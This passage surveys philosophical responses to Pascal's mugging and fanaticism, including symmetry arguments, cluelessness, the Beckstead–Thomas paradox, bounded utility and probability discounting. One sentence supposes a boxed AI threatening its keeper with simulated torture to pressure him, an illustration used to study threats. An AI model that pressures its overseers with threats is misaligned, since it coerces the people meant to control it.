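The argument uses a more general principle of indifference than Elga's, which covers only people in the same subjective state. The general principle gives equal credence to possibilities when you have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, it leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you know nothing about, you could give a probability of ½ to its being red, because it is either red or not, or 1/10, because it might be any of ten colours. The philosopher James Lenman rejects this sort of reasoning and concludes that we can't treat the old lady's dictators as cancelling out. Greaves replies that some restricted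 version of the principle must be correct, even if nobody has managed to state it. Doctors learning from a medical trial, for instance, often start by assuming that no result is more likely than another. Two stories that differ only in which act causes the disaster seem as clear a case as any for applying such a principle.

In a similar argument, one of Yudkowsky's commenters claimed that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP was exactly as likely, a priori, to destroy the universe as to save it. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI using a complexity prior would agree, because the program for one story might be a few bits longer than the program for the other. That difference could depend on something as irrelevant as the programming language, which is a good reason for a person to ignore it. But an AI that had to use one particular language would still act on it.

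### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan use symmetry to argue that Pascal need not hand over his wallet. In their dialogue, a stranger asks whether one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own argument relies on outlandish things having some probability. He can't show that this reward is any less likely than the one he promised.

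Hiller and Hasan explain the mugger's trick in terms of salience. They call a possibility salient when you have included it in your calculation, individually or as part of a long series. The mugger adds one remote reward for paying to Pascal's calculation and leaves out all the remote rewards for refusing. Pascal may ignore the offer provided that each unlikely reward he might get by paying is matched by an equally large and equally probable one he might get by refusing.

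The rewards don't have to be the same for two possibilities to cancel out. For example, Pascal's wallet might grow wings and fly into a sink. Letting the mugger take it home raises the chance that it ends up in the mugger's sink, but keeping it raises the chance that it ends up in Pascal's sink by the same amount.

This doesn't allow you to ignore a possibility merely because it is improbable. The mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of a quadrillion moments in the next second, each with only a tiny chance of being the one. Stepping back lowers the chance for each moment, and no opposite possibility offsets that, so Pascal steps back. For the same reason, Hiller and Hasan don't claim to have a complete answer to Balfour's mugging, which appeals to research on humanity's long-term future. Their solution works there only if the tiny risks to future people have equally likely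 opposites, and they think at least some do.

The solution therefore depends on whether the totals on the two sides are equal. The stranger admits that if they weren't, Pascal might have to take the offer. The stranger thinks Pascal has no reason to favour either side, but Pascal has heard from the mugger and not from the imaginary benefactors.

### Does a threat tell you anything?

One of Yudkowsky's commenters found it very implausible that a threat to kill 3^^^^3 people is "literally zero Bayesian evidence" that the speaker will do it. Even weak evidence would keep the opposite possibilities from cancelling out. Suppose that before he speaks, you think he is as likely to kill them if you refuse as if you comply. If someone who would kill them if you refuse is even 0.1% more likely to send this message than someone who would kill them if you comply, you have the imbalance that left 10^29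 lives at stake above.

Hiller and Hasan argue that a mugger's demand for your wallet is evidence against his claim to have vast powers, because someone with such powers would be unlikely to bother with a wallet. Suppose your initial credence that he has them is 10^-16. Suppose also that a being with these powers has a one in a million chance of making this demand, and an ordinary man in a dark alley has a one in 1,000 chance. His demand should then lower your credence to about 10^-19.

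But another credence changes too. Suppose that every powerful being who would make the demand means what it says. Before he spoke, your credence that he had the powers *and* would reward you for your wallet was 10^-16 × 10^-6 = 10^-22. Now it is 10^-19, a thousand times higher. The message can therefore stop opposite possibilities from cancelling out, even though it rightly makes you less confident that he has the powers.

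Another commenter doubted that people's general honesty counts in the mugger's favour, since he claims to be no ordinary person. If he is telling the truth, what we know about human honesty may not apply to him. If he isn't, he has already lied for profit, but this case doesn't affect the calculation because he couldn't carry out the killings he threatens. The calculation therefore depends on how honest such beings are when they threaten people, and nobody has data on that.

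You can infer a little about the mugger's aims from his threat. Someone who wants five dollars has an obvious reason to punish refusal but no obvious reason to punish payment. If he would kill his victims whatever you did, their deaths don't affect whether you should pay. But a civilization that wanted to discourage extortion might send the same threat and reward everyone who ignored it. Paying can also lead to a loss as large as the one threatened. If word gets around that you pay, more people will threaten you, and you may have nothing left when one of them is telling the truth about 3^^^^3 lives.

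These considerations are real, but they are not exactly symmetrical in the way Greaves's two stories about the dictator are. The argument from exact symmetry fails once someone has actually threatened you. That doesn't mean you should comply, because the evidence may favour refusing.

### What if nobody has sent the threat?

Roko's basilisk is a threat that a person imagined and wrote down, not one that any AI has ever made. Anyone could do the same for a machine with the opposite policy. If imagining a threat were evidence for it, you could cancel that evidence by imagining the reverse.

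A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that even a stray thought might carry some information, since whoever runs our simulation could have planted it. But a simulator who wanted us to resist could have planted the same thought to see what we would do. In this case, each story does seem to have a matching opposite.

Roko did offer an argument, though, and an argument can stop opposite threats and promises from cancelling out as easily as a message can. Even if you think his argument almost certainly fails, you may give it a small chance of being right. There is also a chance that a benevolent AI would oppose people who fund extortionists, and those two chances needn't be equal. But the basilisk mainly threatens you, so a small difference between them matters only if the punishment is extraordinarily long or severe.

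### What if you can't compare the two sides?

Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple* cluelessness and considers it harmless. She worries more about *complex* cluelessness, in which you have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better, different reasons to think the other act's will, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Its evaluators count the young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, which could matter far more than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't mirror images, so symmetry doesn't justify giving the two conclusions equal credence. A threat someone has really made is more like this case than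 the old lady's.

You could still pick the credences that seem best to you and maximize expected value, and Greaves allows that this may be right. She also explores the idea that your evidence supports only a set of probability assignments, like the ranges Weatherson recommends for Dr. Evil. Suppose the probability that complying saves the 10^52 lives, minus the probability that it dooms them, could reasonably be anything from −10^-23 to 10^-23. The expected effect of complying then ranges from a loss of 10^29 lives to a gain of 10^29. Greaves considers three rules for such cases.

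| Rule | When you may do something | What it implies here |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No single alternative is better on every assignment | You may comply or refuse |
| Restrictive | No alternative is better on any assignment | You may do neither |
| Supervaluational | Definitely if it does best on every assignment, definitely not if something beats it on each one, and otherwise there is no fact of the matter | It is indeterminate whether you may comply, and whether you may refuse |

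Greaves tentatively prefers the third, because it best explains why these choices feel uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, you could pick either option, as you would between two identical items. But she also notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children often has the same structure, and most people make those decisions without being paralysed, so the discomfort may not be a sign of anything deep.

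Only the liberal rule clearly permits you to refuse, and only because the range includes values on both sides of zero. If the range were 10^-25 to 10^-23, every assignment would favour complying by at least 10^27 lives, and all three rules would require you to comply. The liberal rule is also so permissive that it would allow you to give the mugger your life savings, which are as trivial as five dollars beside 10^29 lives. Pulling a drowning child out of a pond affects the future population much as a bed net does. If you are clueless about those effects, then as far as consequences go, the rule would also allow you to walk past her.

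## Must a tiny chance of vast value outweigh a sure good?

Suppose you have concluded that there is a 1 in 10^20 chance that obeying a mugger would save his victims, and that no opposite possibility offsets it. He now demands that you let someone die whom you could certainly save, instead of asking for five dollars. Should you obey if the number of victims he claims is large enough?

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, however small, a chance at that probability of some large enough finite good is better. If you maximize expected value and think there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, you have to accept fanaticism, because at a probability of p, any prize worth more than 1/p times the sure good has a higher expected value. On this view, a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving more than 10^20 people outweighs saving one person for certain,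 and the same chance of saving more than 10^29 people outweighs saving a billion.

Yudkowsky's mugger relies on fanaticism, because he answers every doubt by naming a larger number. Anyone who would let a billion people die to reduce existential risk by 10^-20 relies on it too. But fanaticism doesn't help the mugger if your credence in his claim falls as fast as he raises the stakes.

The boxed AI's keeper doesn't have to be a fanatic to fear its threat of torture. If he is probably a simulated copy, the harm is likely, and fearing it is ordinary prudence. The AI can still threaten longer or worse torture when he is almost certainly not a copy, but that threat works only if he is fanatical about his own suffering, letting a tiny chance of vast suffering outweigh a sure good.

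Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a choice that involves no threat. You can give $2,000 to a charity that would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria, or to one studying how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that funding the research would determine whether blissful simulated minds can go on living forever. Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, and notes that the argument also works with a large enough finite number of minds. If you maximize expected value, you should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. He finds this counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse.

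### One small step at a time

You can arrive at fanaticism without calculating an expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years but has a very slightly lower chance of working. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years with a slightly lower chance still, and so on.

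Here is what happens if each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by 1%.

| Trades | Chance that the ticket works | Years of happy life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10^100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10^1,000 |
| 4,583 | just under 10^-20 | 10^4,583 |

Solving 0.99^n = 10^-20 for the number of trades gives n ≈ 4,582. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the devil cuts the chance by only 0.1% each time but makes 50,000 trades in an hour. After that many trades your death is almost certain, and you die that night.

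Each trade looked like an improvement. If "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last ticket must be better than the first. The devil could have started with any finite good and continued to any probability above zero, so the reasoning leads to fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that you have three options. You can accept the last ticket, which they call recklessness. You can refuse one of the trades, however much the devil adds to the prize, which they call timidity. Or you can accept that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. That means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

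Giving up transitivity can lose you money. Suppose you would pay a penny for each of the 4,583 trades because each seems worth it. You would then pay another penny to swap the last ticket for the first, because a sure year of life seems better than almost certain death. You would end up with the ticket you started with and about $46 less. The philosopher Larry Temkin has examined the case against transitivity at length. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give it up, but they think their paradox could reasonably make someone more confident in doing so.

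### What is wrong with refusing a trade?

Most people would probably stop trading at some point, but then there must be a particular trade at which they would turn down any increase in the prize, even a trillionfold, to avoid a 1% cut in their chance of getting it.

You might defend this by saying that a small cut in the chance of something wonderful is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with an example in which you have a 10% chance of winning a raffle, and a machine saves 1,000 people if you win. Suppose you are timid here, and wouldn't swap this for a 9.9% chance of saving more people, no matter how many.

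Now an engineer offers to adjust the machine. If you win, it will save 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That is surely an improvement, because you almost always save another 9,000 people and at worst lose one. She then offers a second adjustment, which raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand adjustments, the machine saves 10^1,003 people 99% of the time and nobody the other 1%. Since you have a 10% chance of winning, you now have a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, which you said was no better than what you had at the start. To be consistent, you would have to reject one of the adjustments.

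Timidity is even harder to defend for threats. Once the threatened torture is long enough, someone who is timid about suffering would accept any increase in its length, however large, to cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%. It is easier to believe that another thousand happy years would eventually add little to a life than that another thousand years of torture would hardly matter.

Wilkinson adds another difficulty. Suppose you think that no prize at a chance of 10^-20 is better than saving one life for sure. You also think that scale doesn't matter, so if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when you multiply everything at stake in both by the same amount. The chance can be lowered from certainty to 10^-20 in tiny steps. If a large enough increase in the prize could justify each step at some scale, it could do so at every scale, and the steps together would lead to fanaticism. So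 for at least one step, no increase is enough. You might have to say, for example, that a 1.00001% chance of curing one headache is no worse than a 1% chance of saving any number of lives. You could avoid this by letting scale matter, but then you would rank two pairs of gambles differently even though the pairs differ only in scale.

He also doubts that our intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much trust. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. People who can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000,000 are unlikely to have reliable intuitions about 1 in 10^20. But this only weakens the case against fanaticism, and our intuitions about 10^20 lives are also poor.

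### Should ancient Egypt matter?

One objection to the view that we should maximize people's average happiness is that whether you should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they count towards the average. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem.

Suppose you avoid fanaticism by holding that the value of a world levels off as it gains more happy people. If n million happy people have ever lived, its value is n/(n + 100), which never reaches 1. You can create 10 million happy lives for certain, or take a 10% chance of creating 800 million. If nobody else has ever lived, the sure option adds 10/110 ≈ 0.091 and the gamble adds 0.1 × 800/900 ≈ 0.089, so you should take the sure option. But if 100 million people lived happily in ancient Egypt, the world's value starts at 0.5. The sure option now adds about 0.024 and the gamble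 adds 0.04, so you should gamble. Your choice therefore depends on how many happy Egyptians there were, even though you can't affect them.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a formula that avoids this by making each additional happy life worth half as much as the one before. A hundred million happy Egyptians would then shrink everything at stake in your decision by the same proportion, so your ranking of the options would not change.

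But if you extend the formula to miserable lives, each additional one is twice as bad as the one before. A 10^-20 chance of 67 miserable lives would then be worse than one miserable life for certain, because 2^67 is more than 10^20. You could refuse every promise of vast happiness and still give in to a mugger who threatened a few dozen people with misery. Russell proves more generally that, given some other plausible principles, anyone who ignores the Egyptians has to be a fanatic about either good outcomes or bad ones.

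Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument about people in a distant galaxy. Russell gives a shorter version, which can be explained with a playing card. You will draw a card at random, so each suit has a probability of ¼. You can either create one happy life for certain or gamble on creating five if you draw a spade. By coincidence, the number of happy people in the distant galaxy also depends on the suit.

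| Happy lives | Spade | Heart | Diamond | Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option, here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble, here | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sure option plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble plus galaxy | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with the sure option, and 1, 2, 3 or 5 with the gamble. The gamble is therefore better overall by stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If the people in the distant galaxy are irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better when you consider only what happens here.

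With 10^20 equally likely cases instead of four, the same reasoning implies that a 10^-20 chance of 10^20 + 1 happy lives is better than one happy life for certain. The argument doesn't assume that you should maximize expected value. To reject it, you have to accept either that the distant galaxy matters or that a prospect can be worse even though it is at least as likely to reach every level of value.

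It is odd for a distant galaxy to depend on which card you draw. In another of Wilkinson's arguments, the background has nothing to do with your choice. Archaeologists know even less about the ancient Indus Valley than about Egypt, so you may be very uncertain how much happiness there was. If you reject fanaticism, you don't consider some risky option better than some safe one. But if your uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough, adding its unknown happiness to both options can make the risky one stochastically dominant.

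So the risky option is now the better choice. But you also know that if archaeologists found out exactly how happy the people of the Indus Valley were, you would no longer think the risky option better, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to need years of digging to reach a judgement that you already know you would reach.

### Can all these principles be true?

The arguments for fanaticism seem strong because the principles behind them are plausible. Russell's main objection is that those principles contradict one another unless they are restricted. He shows this with a version of the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli invented in 1713.

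You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, you create 2 happy lives; if it takes two, you create 4; if it takes three, 8, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected number, so the expected number is infinite, even though half the time you create only 2.

The card argument relied on separability, the principle that if one prospect here is better than another, it stays better when you add the same distant prospect to both. Two more games, X and Y, add the toss of a bonus coin to the ordinary game, W. In X, you create one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one less than twice the number of lives in W if it lands tails. In Y, these two results are reversed. If W gives 8 lives and the bonus coin lands heads, X gives 1 and Y gives 15.

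1. X has a ½ chance of 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7 and so on. That is always one life fewer than W gives at the same probability, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason.
2. By separability, playing W here and W in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and W there. That in turn is better than playing X here and Y there.
3. But X and Y together always give exactly twice as many lives as W. In the example, 1 + 15 = 8 + 8.

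So two copies of W, decided by the same tosses, must be better than a pair of games that always produces exactly as many lives as they do, which is impossible. Russell adapted this argument from a result that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2009 and that Zach Goodsell applied to population ethics. If only the number of happy lives matters and that number has no upper limit, you can't accept both stochastic dominance and separability in full.

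Restricting separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes removes the contradiction, and the card argument still works. But Russell asks why anyone should believe the restricted principle. The natural reason is that people we can't affect are irrelevant to what we should do, and if that is a good reason, it supports the unrestricted principle too. This challenge is fair but not decisive, because a principle can hold in finite cases and fail in some infinite ones. For example, reordering a finite list of numbers never changes its total, and people don't reject that rule because it fails for some infinite lists.

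Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley has a more serious problem. It relies on a reflection principle: if you wouldn't think A better than B after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer was, you shouldn't think so now. Suppose you can choose between two St. Petersburg games with separate coins, and the second always gives one more life than the first for the same number of tosses. By stochastic dominance, you should choose the second.

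But suppose you then find out how the second game went. If it gave 9 lives, you would rather have chosen the first game, whose expected number of lives is unlimited. The same is true if it gave 1,025, or any other number. So you should choose the second game even though you know you will regret it however it turns out, which violates the reflection principle.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can't escape this by giving up expected value. For any good, a fanatic must accept that there is some prize for which a ½ chance is better than that good for certain, a second prize for which a ¼ chance is better than the first for certain, a third for which a ⅛ chance is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these prizes at those chances is then better than any prize you could win in it. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs call such prospects improper. Russell uses them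 to prove that stochastic dominance and the reflection principle together rule out fanaticism, so Wilkinson can't use both to argue for it.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson replies to Russell and Goodsell that the argument about Egypt has defensible premises and remains compelling. Russell hasn't decided whether fanaticism is true. People who reject it can keep stochastic dominance and the reflection principle, but they must then either let what happened in ancient Egypt affect their choices or deny that making things better in one place can always make up for making them worse in another. So refusing the mugger isn't clearly irrational, but refusing on principle means giving up something that seems obvious.

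### From vast stakes back to infinite ones

Bostrom's mugger promised only finite rewards, but a fanatic must also accept gambles on infinite ones. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a hundred good years for certain, the same chance of living forever must also be better than those hundred years. Beckstead and Thomas call the result infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite good is better than a guarantee of any finite good.

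They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that an infinite good is impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build a finite utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve an infinite good. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as their hopes fade, because they may never become completely certain that it is futile.

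For now, seeking infinite value might mean doing much the same things as protecting the long-term future, because a flourishing civilization would be better able to find it. But the reasons would still be strange. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be that you could live long enough for someone to offer you eternal happiness, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor benefit.

Even a little credence in fanaticism can be enough to make you act like a fanatic. Many philosophers think you should treat uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts, weighting what each theory says is at stake by your credence in it. Suppose you give a credence of 0.99 to a theory on which value can't exceed 100 and 0.01 to one on which it has no limit. The first theory contributes at most 99 to the total, but the second can contribute any amount, so you have to act like a fanatic.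 Beckstead and Thomas point out that this could equally be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty. You could instead follow the theory you find most credible, but you would then ignore all the others, even if you were only slightly less confident in them.

### Who accepts fanaticism?

Wilkinson counts Pascal, Parfit and Alan Hájek among the few defenders of fanaticism, and says that even they mostly accept its verdicts because those verdicts follow from expected value theory. He lists Bostrom among its critics, since Bostrom presented Pascal's mugging as a reduction to absurdity. Beckstead's 2013 thesis and work by Amanda Askell treat even a weak form of fanaticism as a reason to reject a moral theory that implies it. Others would cap utility, as the economist Kenneth Arrow did, or ignore very small probabilities, as Bradley Monton does.

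Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, leaves room for a middle position by distinguishing between denying that you must be a fanatic and claiming that you must not be. He notes that most real decisions aren't choices between a certainty and a tiny chance. Your candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without your vote and a very slightly higher chance with it. Similarly, an action might very slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving this century. If it is irrational to give up a sure good for a 10^-20 chance of a vast one, it seems just as irrational to give it up to add 10^-20 to a 50% chance of a vast one.

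Tarsney proves that you can't forbid all trades of a sure good for a tiny chance of vast value without giving up one of three plausible principles: your preferences shouldn't be circular, they should satisfy a weak dominance principle, and any outcome could be made better or worse. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a permissive view, on which you needn't prefer either the sure good or the long shot, nor need you consider them equally good. On this view, rationality doesn't require you to pay the mugger, but paying him wouldn't be irrational.

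Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) appeared in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*, the journal that had published Wilkinson's defence. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) raises a difficulty for one of the main routes to fanaticism, which is to add up the value of all lives, whenever they occur, and maximize the expected total.

His difficulty resembles the one posed by the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses. The prizes multiplied by their probabilities are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on. Adding these terms in different orders can give any total, so the game has no expected value. Any larger gamble that includes some chance of playing it also has none.

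Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may be like this. Settlements could spread through space until the expansion of the universe had carried them too far apart for any disaster to reach them all, and they could keep multiplying. Life in them might be good or miserable on average. In his model, the probability of a very large total falls so slowly as the total grows that the good possibilities add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity. If you give this model any credence, every option has an undefined expected value, much as in de Blanc's theorem about computable hypotheses. You then couldn't use expected value to show that paying the mugger was better than refusing, or that saving a life was better than doing nothing. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of expected value theory could still compare such options, so he doesn't conclude that you must be averse to risk.

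Eric Schwitzgebel draws a simpler lesson from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), he argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and that we can sometimes ignore it without being irrational when it leads to paradox. That may be the best advice for someone who meets a mugger, but it helps less in the deathbed case, where the first few trades are plainly good and the prizes grow huge only gradually.

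## What can replace unlimited expected value, and at what cost?

Suppose a mugger says that 10^52 simulated minds will suffer unless you pay him five dollars, and you give his story a probability of 10^-20. Suppose too that you would spend up to $10 million to spare one mind that suffering. Paying then has the higher expected value, because it spares an expected 10^-20 × 10^52 = 10^32 minds. Some other decision rules let you refuse, but each of them gives bad results in other cases.

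One argument for maximizing expected value is that it works out best in the long run, as it does for a casino. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that this depends on which gambles you will face. If you met one such mugger every second, you would wait about three trillion years, on average, for one who was telling the truth.

The other main argument starts from axioms about rational preference. Under one axiom, Independence, if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a lottery ticket that might win X to an otherwise identical ticket that might win Y. People who satisfy the axioms choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome counts in their decisions. But as Kosonen notes, the standard axioms also require utility to have limits. So they don't support the mugger's argument, which works only if utility has no upper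 limit or a very high one.

### What if total harm has a limit?

Let the disutility of n victims be

1 − e^(−n/k).

This starts at 0 when there are no victims and approaches 1 without passing it. k determines how quickly the curve flattens. While n is much smaller than k, each victim adds about 1/k. When n reaches k, the total is 63% of the limit.

The threat's weight is its probability times its disutility, so it is always less than 10^-20 × 1, however many victims the mugger names. One victim counts for about 1/k, so the threat matters less than sparing 10^-20 × k victims for certain. How much you should pay the mugger therefore depends on k.

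| k | Equivalent number of victims spared for certain | Most you should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^-10 | a tenth of a cent |
| 10^13 | 10^-7 | $1 |
| 10^14 | 10^-6 | $10 |
| 10^20 | 1 | $10 million |

You can keep your five dollars if k is below 50 trillion. But if you gave the mugger's claim a probability of 10^-16, as Pascal does in Bostrom's story, k would have to be below five billion, which is fewer people than are alive today. A limit low enough to protect you from fairly credible muggers will also affect how you weigh disasters on Earth.

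If k is ten billion, a hundred billion victims have a disutility of 0.99995. Raising the number of victims to 10^52 adds less than 0.00005, so all the extra victims together count for less than the first half a million.

Kosonen describes a case from Beckstead and Thomas that shows how bad this is. You must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, a trillion minds suffer on heads, and one child gets a lollipop on tails. In the second, 10^52 minds suffer on heads, and two children get lollipops on tails. On the curve above, the extra victims add only about 4 × 10^-44. Even if a lollipop matters only a trillionth as much as one victim, the second lollipop counts for 10^-22, so you should choose the second gamble.

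Kosonen also proves that limited utility can favor an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people, if outcomes are judged by total well-being. Suppose a trillion people are at risk and disutility is capped at 1. You can let a random half of them suffer, which gives each person a 50% risk, or take a 60% chance that they all suffer. The first option has a disutility of almost 1, and the second has an expected disutility of 0.6. Limited utility therefore favors the second, even though it raises everyone's risk.

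A defender can reply that the curve measures how much weight harm gets in a decision, and that the last victim still suffers as much as the first. The curve also gives sensible answers for ordinary numbers of people. With k at ten billion, harm to a million people counts 999,950 times as much as harm to one.

However, that is true only if you count from zero. If a hundred billion minds are already suffering elsewhere, you are on the flat part of the curve, and you should spend at most about $450 to spare your neighbor, rather than $10 million. The same problem arises if you let the happiness of ancient Egyptians affect your choices. You could count only the victims your own choice affects, but then your answer would depend on whether you made a thousand decisions separately or all at once.

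Limits on utility can even make you prefer an unlikely benefit to a larger, much likelier one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the past was good, and that a further benefit would then add only 1/22,000 as much utility as it would if the past was miserable. A policy that helps one citizen in twenty only if the conspiracy theory is true then has a higher expected utility than one that helps every citizen only if it is false.

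### Can you ignore tiny probabilities?

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game, thought people should ignore cases with a very small probability. In 2014, Nicholas Smith argued for a weaker version of this rule, on which people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to. Bradley Monton defended Bernoulli's stronger rule in 2019.

The rule needs a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day, something sensible people don't worry about. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought worried nobody. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds. Under any of the three, you would ignore a probability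 of 10^-20 and keep your five dollars.

Under Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal also keeps his wallet, but only narrowly. Pascal gave one chance in 10 quadrillion to the mugger's having magical powers and keeping his promise, which is below the threshold, but one chance in a quadrillion to the powers alone, which is above it. If the mugger convinced Pascal of his honesty, Pascal could no longer ignore the offer, and he would hand over his wallet for a large enough prize.

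Under this rule, a large enough prize still beats any sure good if its probability is just above the threshold, but no prize counts at all if its probability is just below. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of creating 10^80 lives could then be no better than a chance of creating one, because its probability was a trillionth of a percent too low. You could make the threshold vague, since it is also vague which long shots are foolish, but the drop from overwhelming importance to none would still be steep.

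The effect of ignoring small probabilities also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a mugger will torture some of his simulated minds, choosing how many at random between 1 and 10^20. Each exact number then has a probability of 10^-22. If you ignore every outcome that improbable, you ignore the entire 1% chance of mass torture.

Another objection is that someone who treats tiny risks as zero has no reason to remove them, even when doing so has no downside. If you could remove the 10^-20 risk to 10^52 minds by pressing a button, you obviously should, but they would consider pressing it no better than leaving it alone. That violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and might be better. Smith, Monton and Yoaav Isaacs (2016) have all discussed this problem. You could use tiny probabilities only to break ties,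 but Kosonen says this still violates dominance in more complicated cases.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a much worse one. They would also refuse any bet on something they had excluded, however generous the odds.

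Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. You rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, set aside a thin slice of probability at each end, and calculate the expected value of the rest. You use the slices only to break ties. The 1% chance of torture still counts under this rule, because most of that 1% lies outside the slice. Removing a risk also always counts as an improvement if nothing else gets worse.

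Under tail discounting, you may still have to pay the mugger. Suppose you already think there is a 1% chance that 10^52 simulated minds will suffer, whatever you do. That outcome is too probable to fall entirely within the slice of worst outcomes that the rule ignores. Refusing to pay raises its probability by nearly 10^-20, and that increase counts in full. Adding 10^-20 to humanity's 50% chance of survival also counts in full. Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine the case for putting the far future first, though it may change which projects to favor.

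You could instead ignore the chance that your choice will make a difference whenever that chance is small enough. That rules out paying the mugger, but it creates a problem when many people face the same choice. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many people each operate a defense system with only a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although together they could almost certainly have stopped it. The operators could consider whether the group would make a difference, but then whether you should fire would depend on how many strangers had systems of their own.

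### Can someone exploit you for ignoring them?

Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited through a money pump, a series of offers that leads them to a guaranteed loss even though they think each choice is sensible.

Suppose your threshold is one in a million. You hold a ticket that will save ten people if a machine starts, and the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting. If it does, someone will offer to exchange your ticket for one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion people.

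1. At the moment, the second ticket has only a 1 in 10 million chance of saving anyone. You ignore that, so you prefer to keep yours.
2. If the machine starts, the second ticket's chance rises to 1 in 10,000. You can't ignore that, and it would save an expected 100,000 people, so you will accept the exchange.
3. You can foresee this. So if someone offers to cancel the exchange now for a small fee, you pay it.

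You have paid to keep a ticket that you could have kept for nothing by saying no later. This happens because your preferences violate Independence. You prefer the second ticket to the first once the machine has started, but you prefer the first to the second when each is only part of a larger gamble.

You could avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it. You would then keep your ticket even after the machine started, when by your own rule exchanging it would save far more people. Kosonen considers various ways to avoid exploitation but concludes that this money pump makes the rule less plausible.

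Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule for which small probabilities to ignore, including tail discounting, either still recommends some fanatical gambles or gives you circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

### What if you only reject clearly worse options?

A more modest rule is to avoid any option that is stochastically dominated, meaning that another option is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. In the mugger's case, taken alone, neither option dominates, because refusing is almost certain to turn out better but only refusing can lead to the disaster. The rule therefore allows either.

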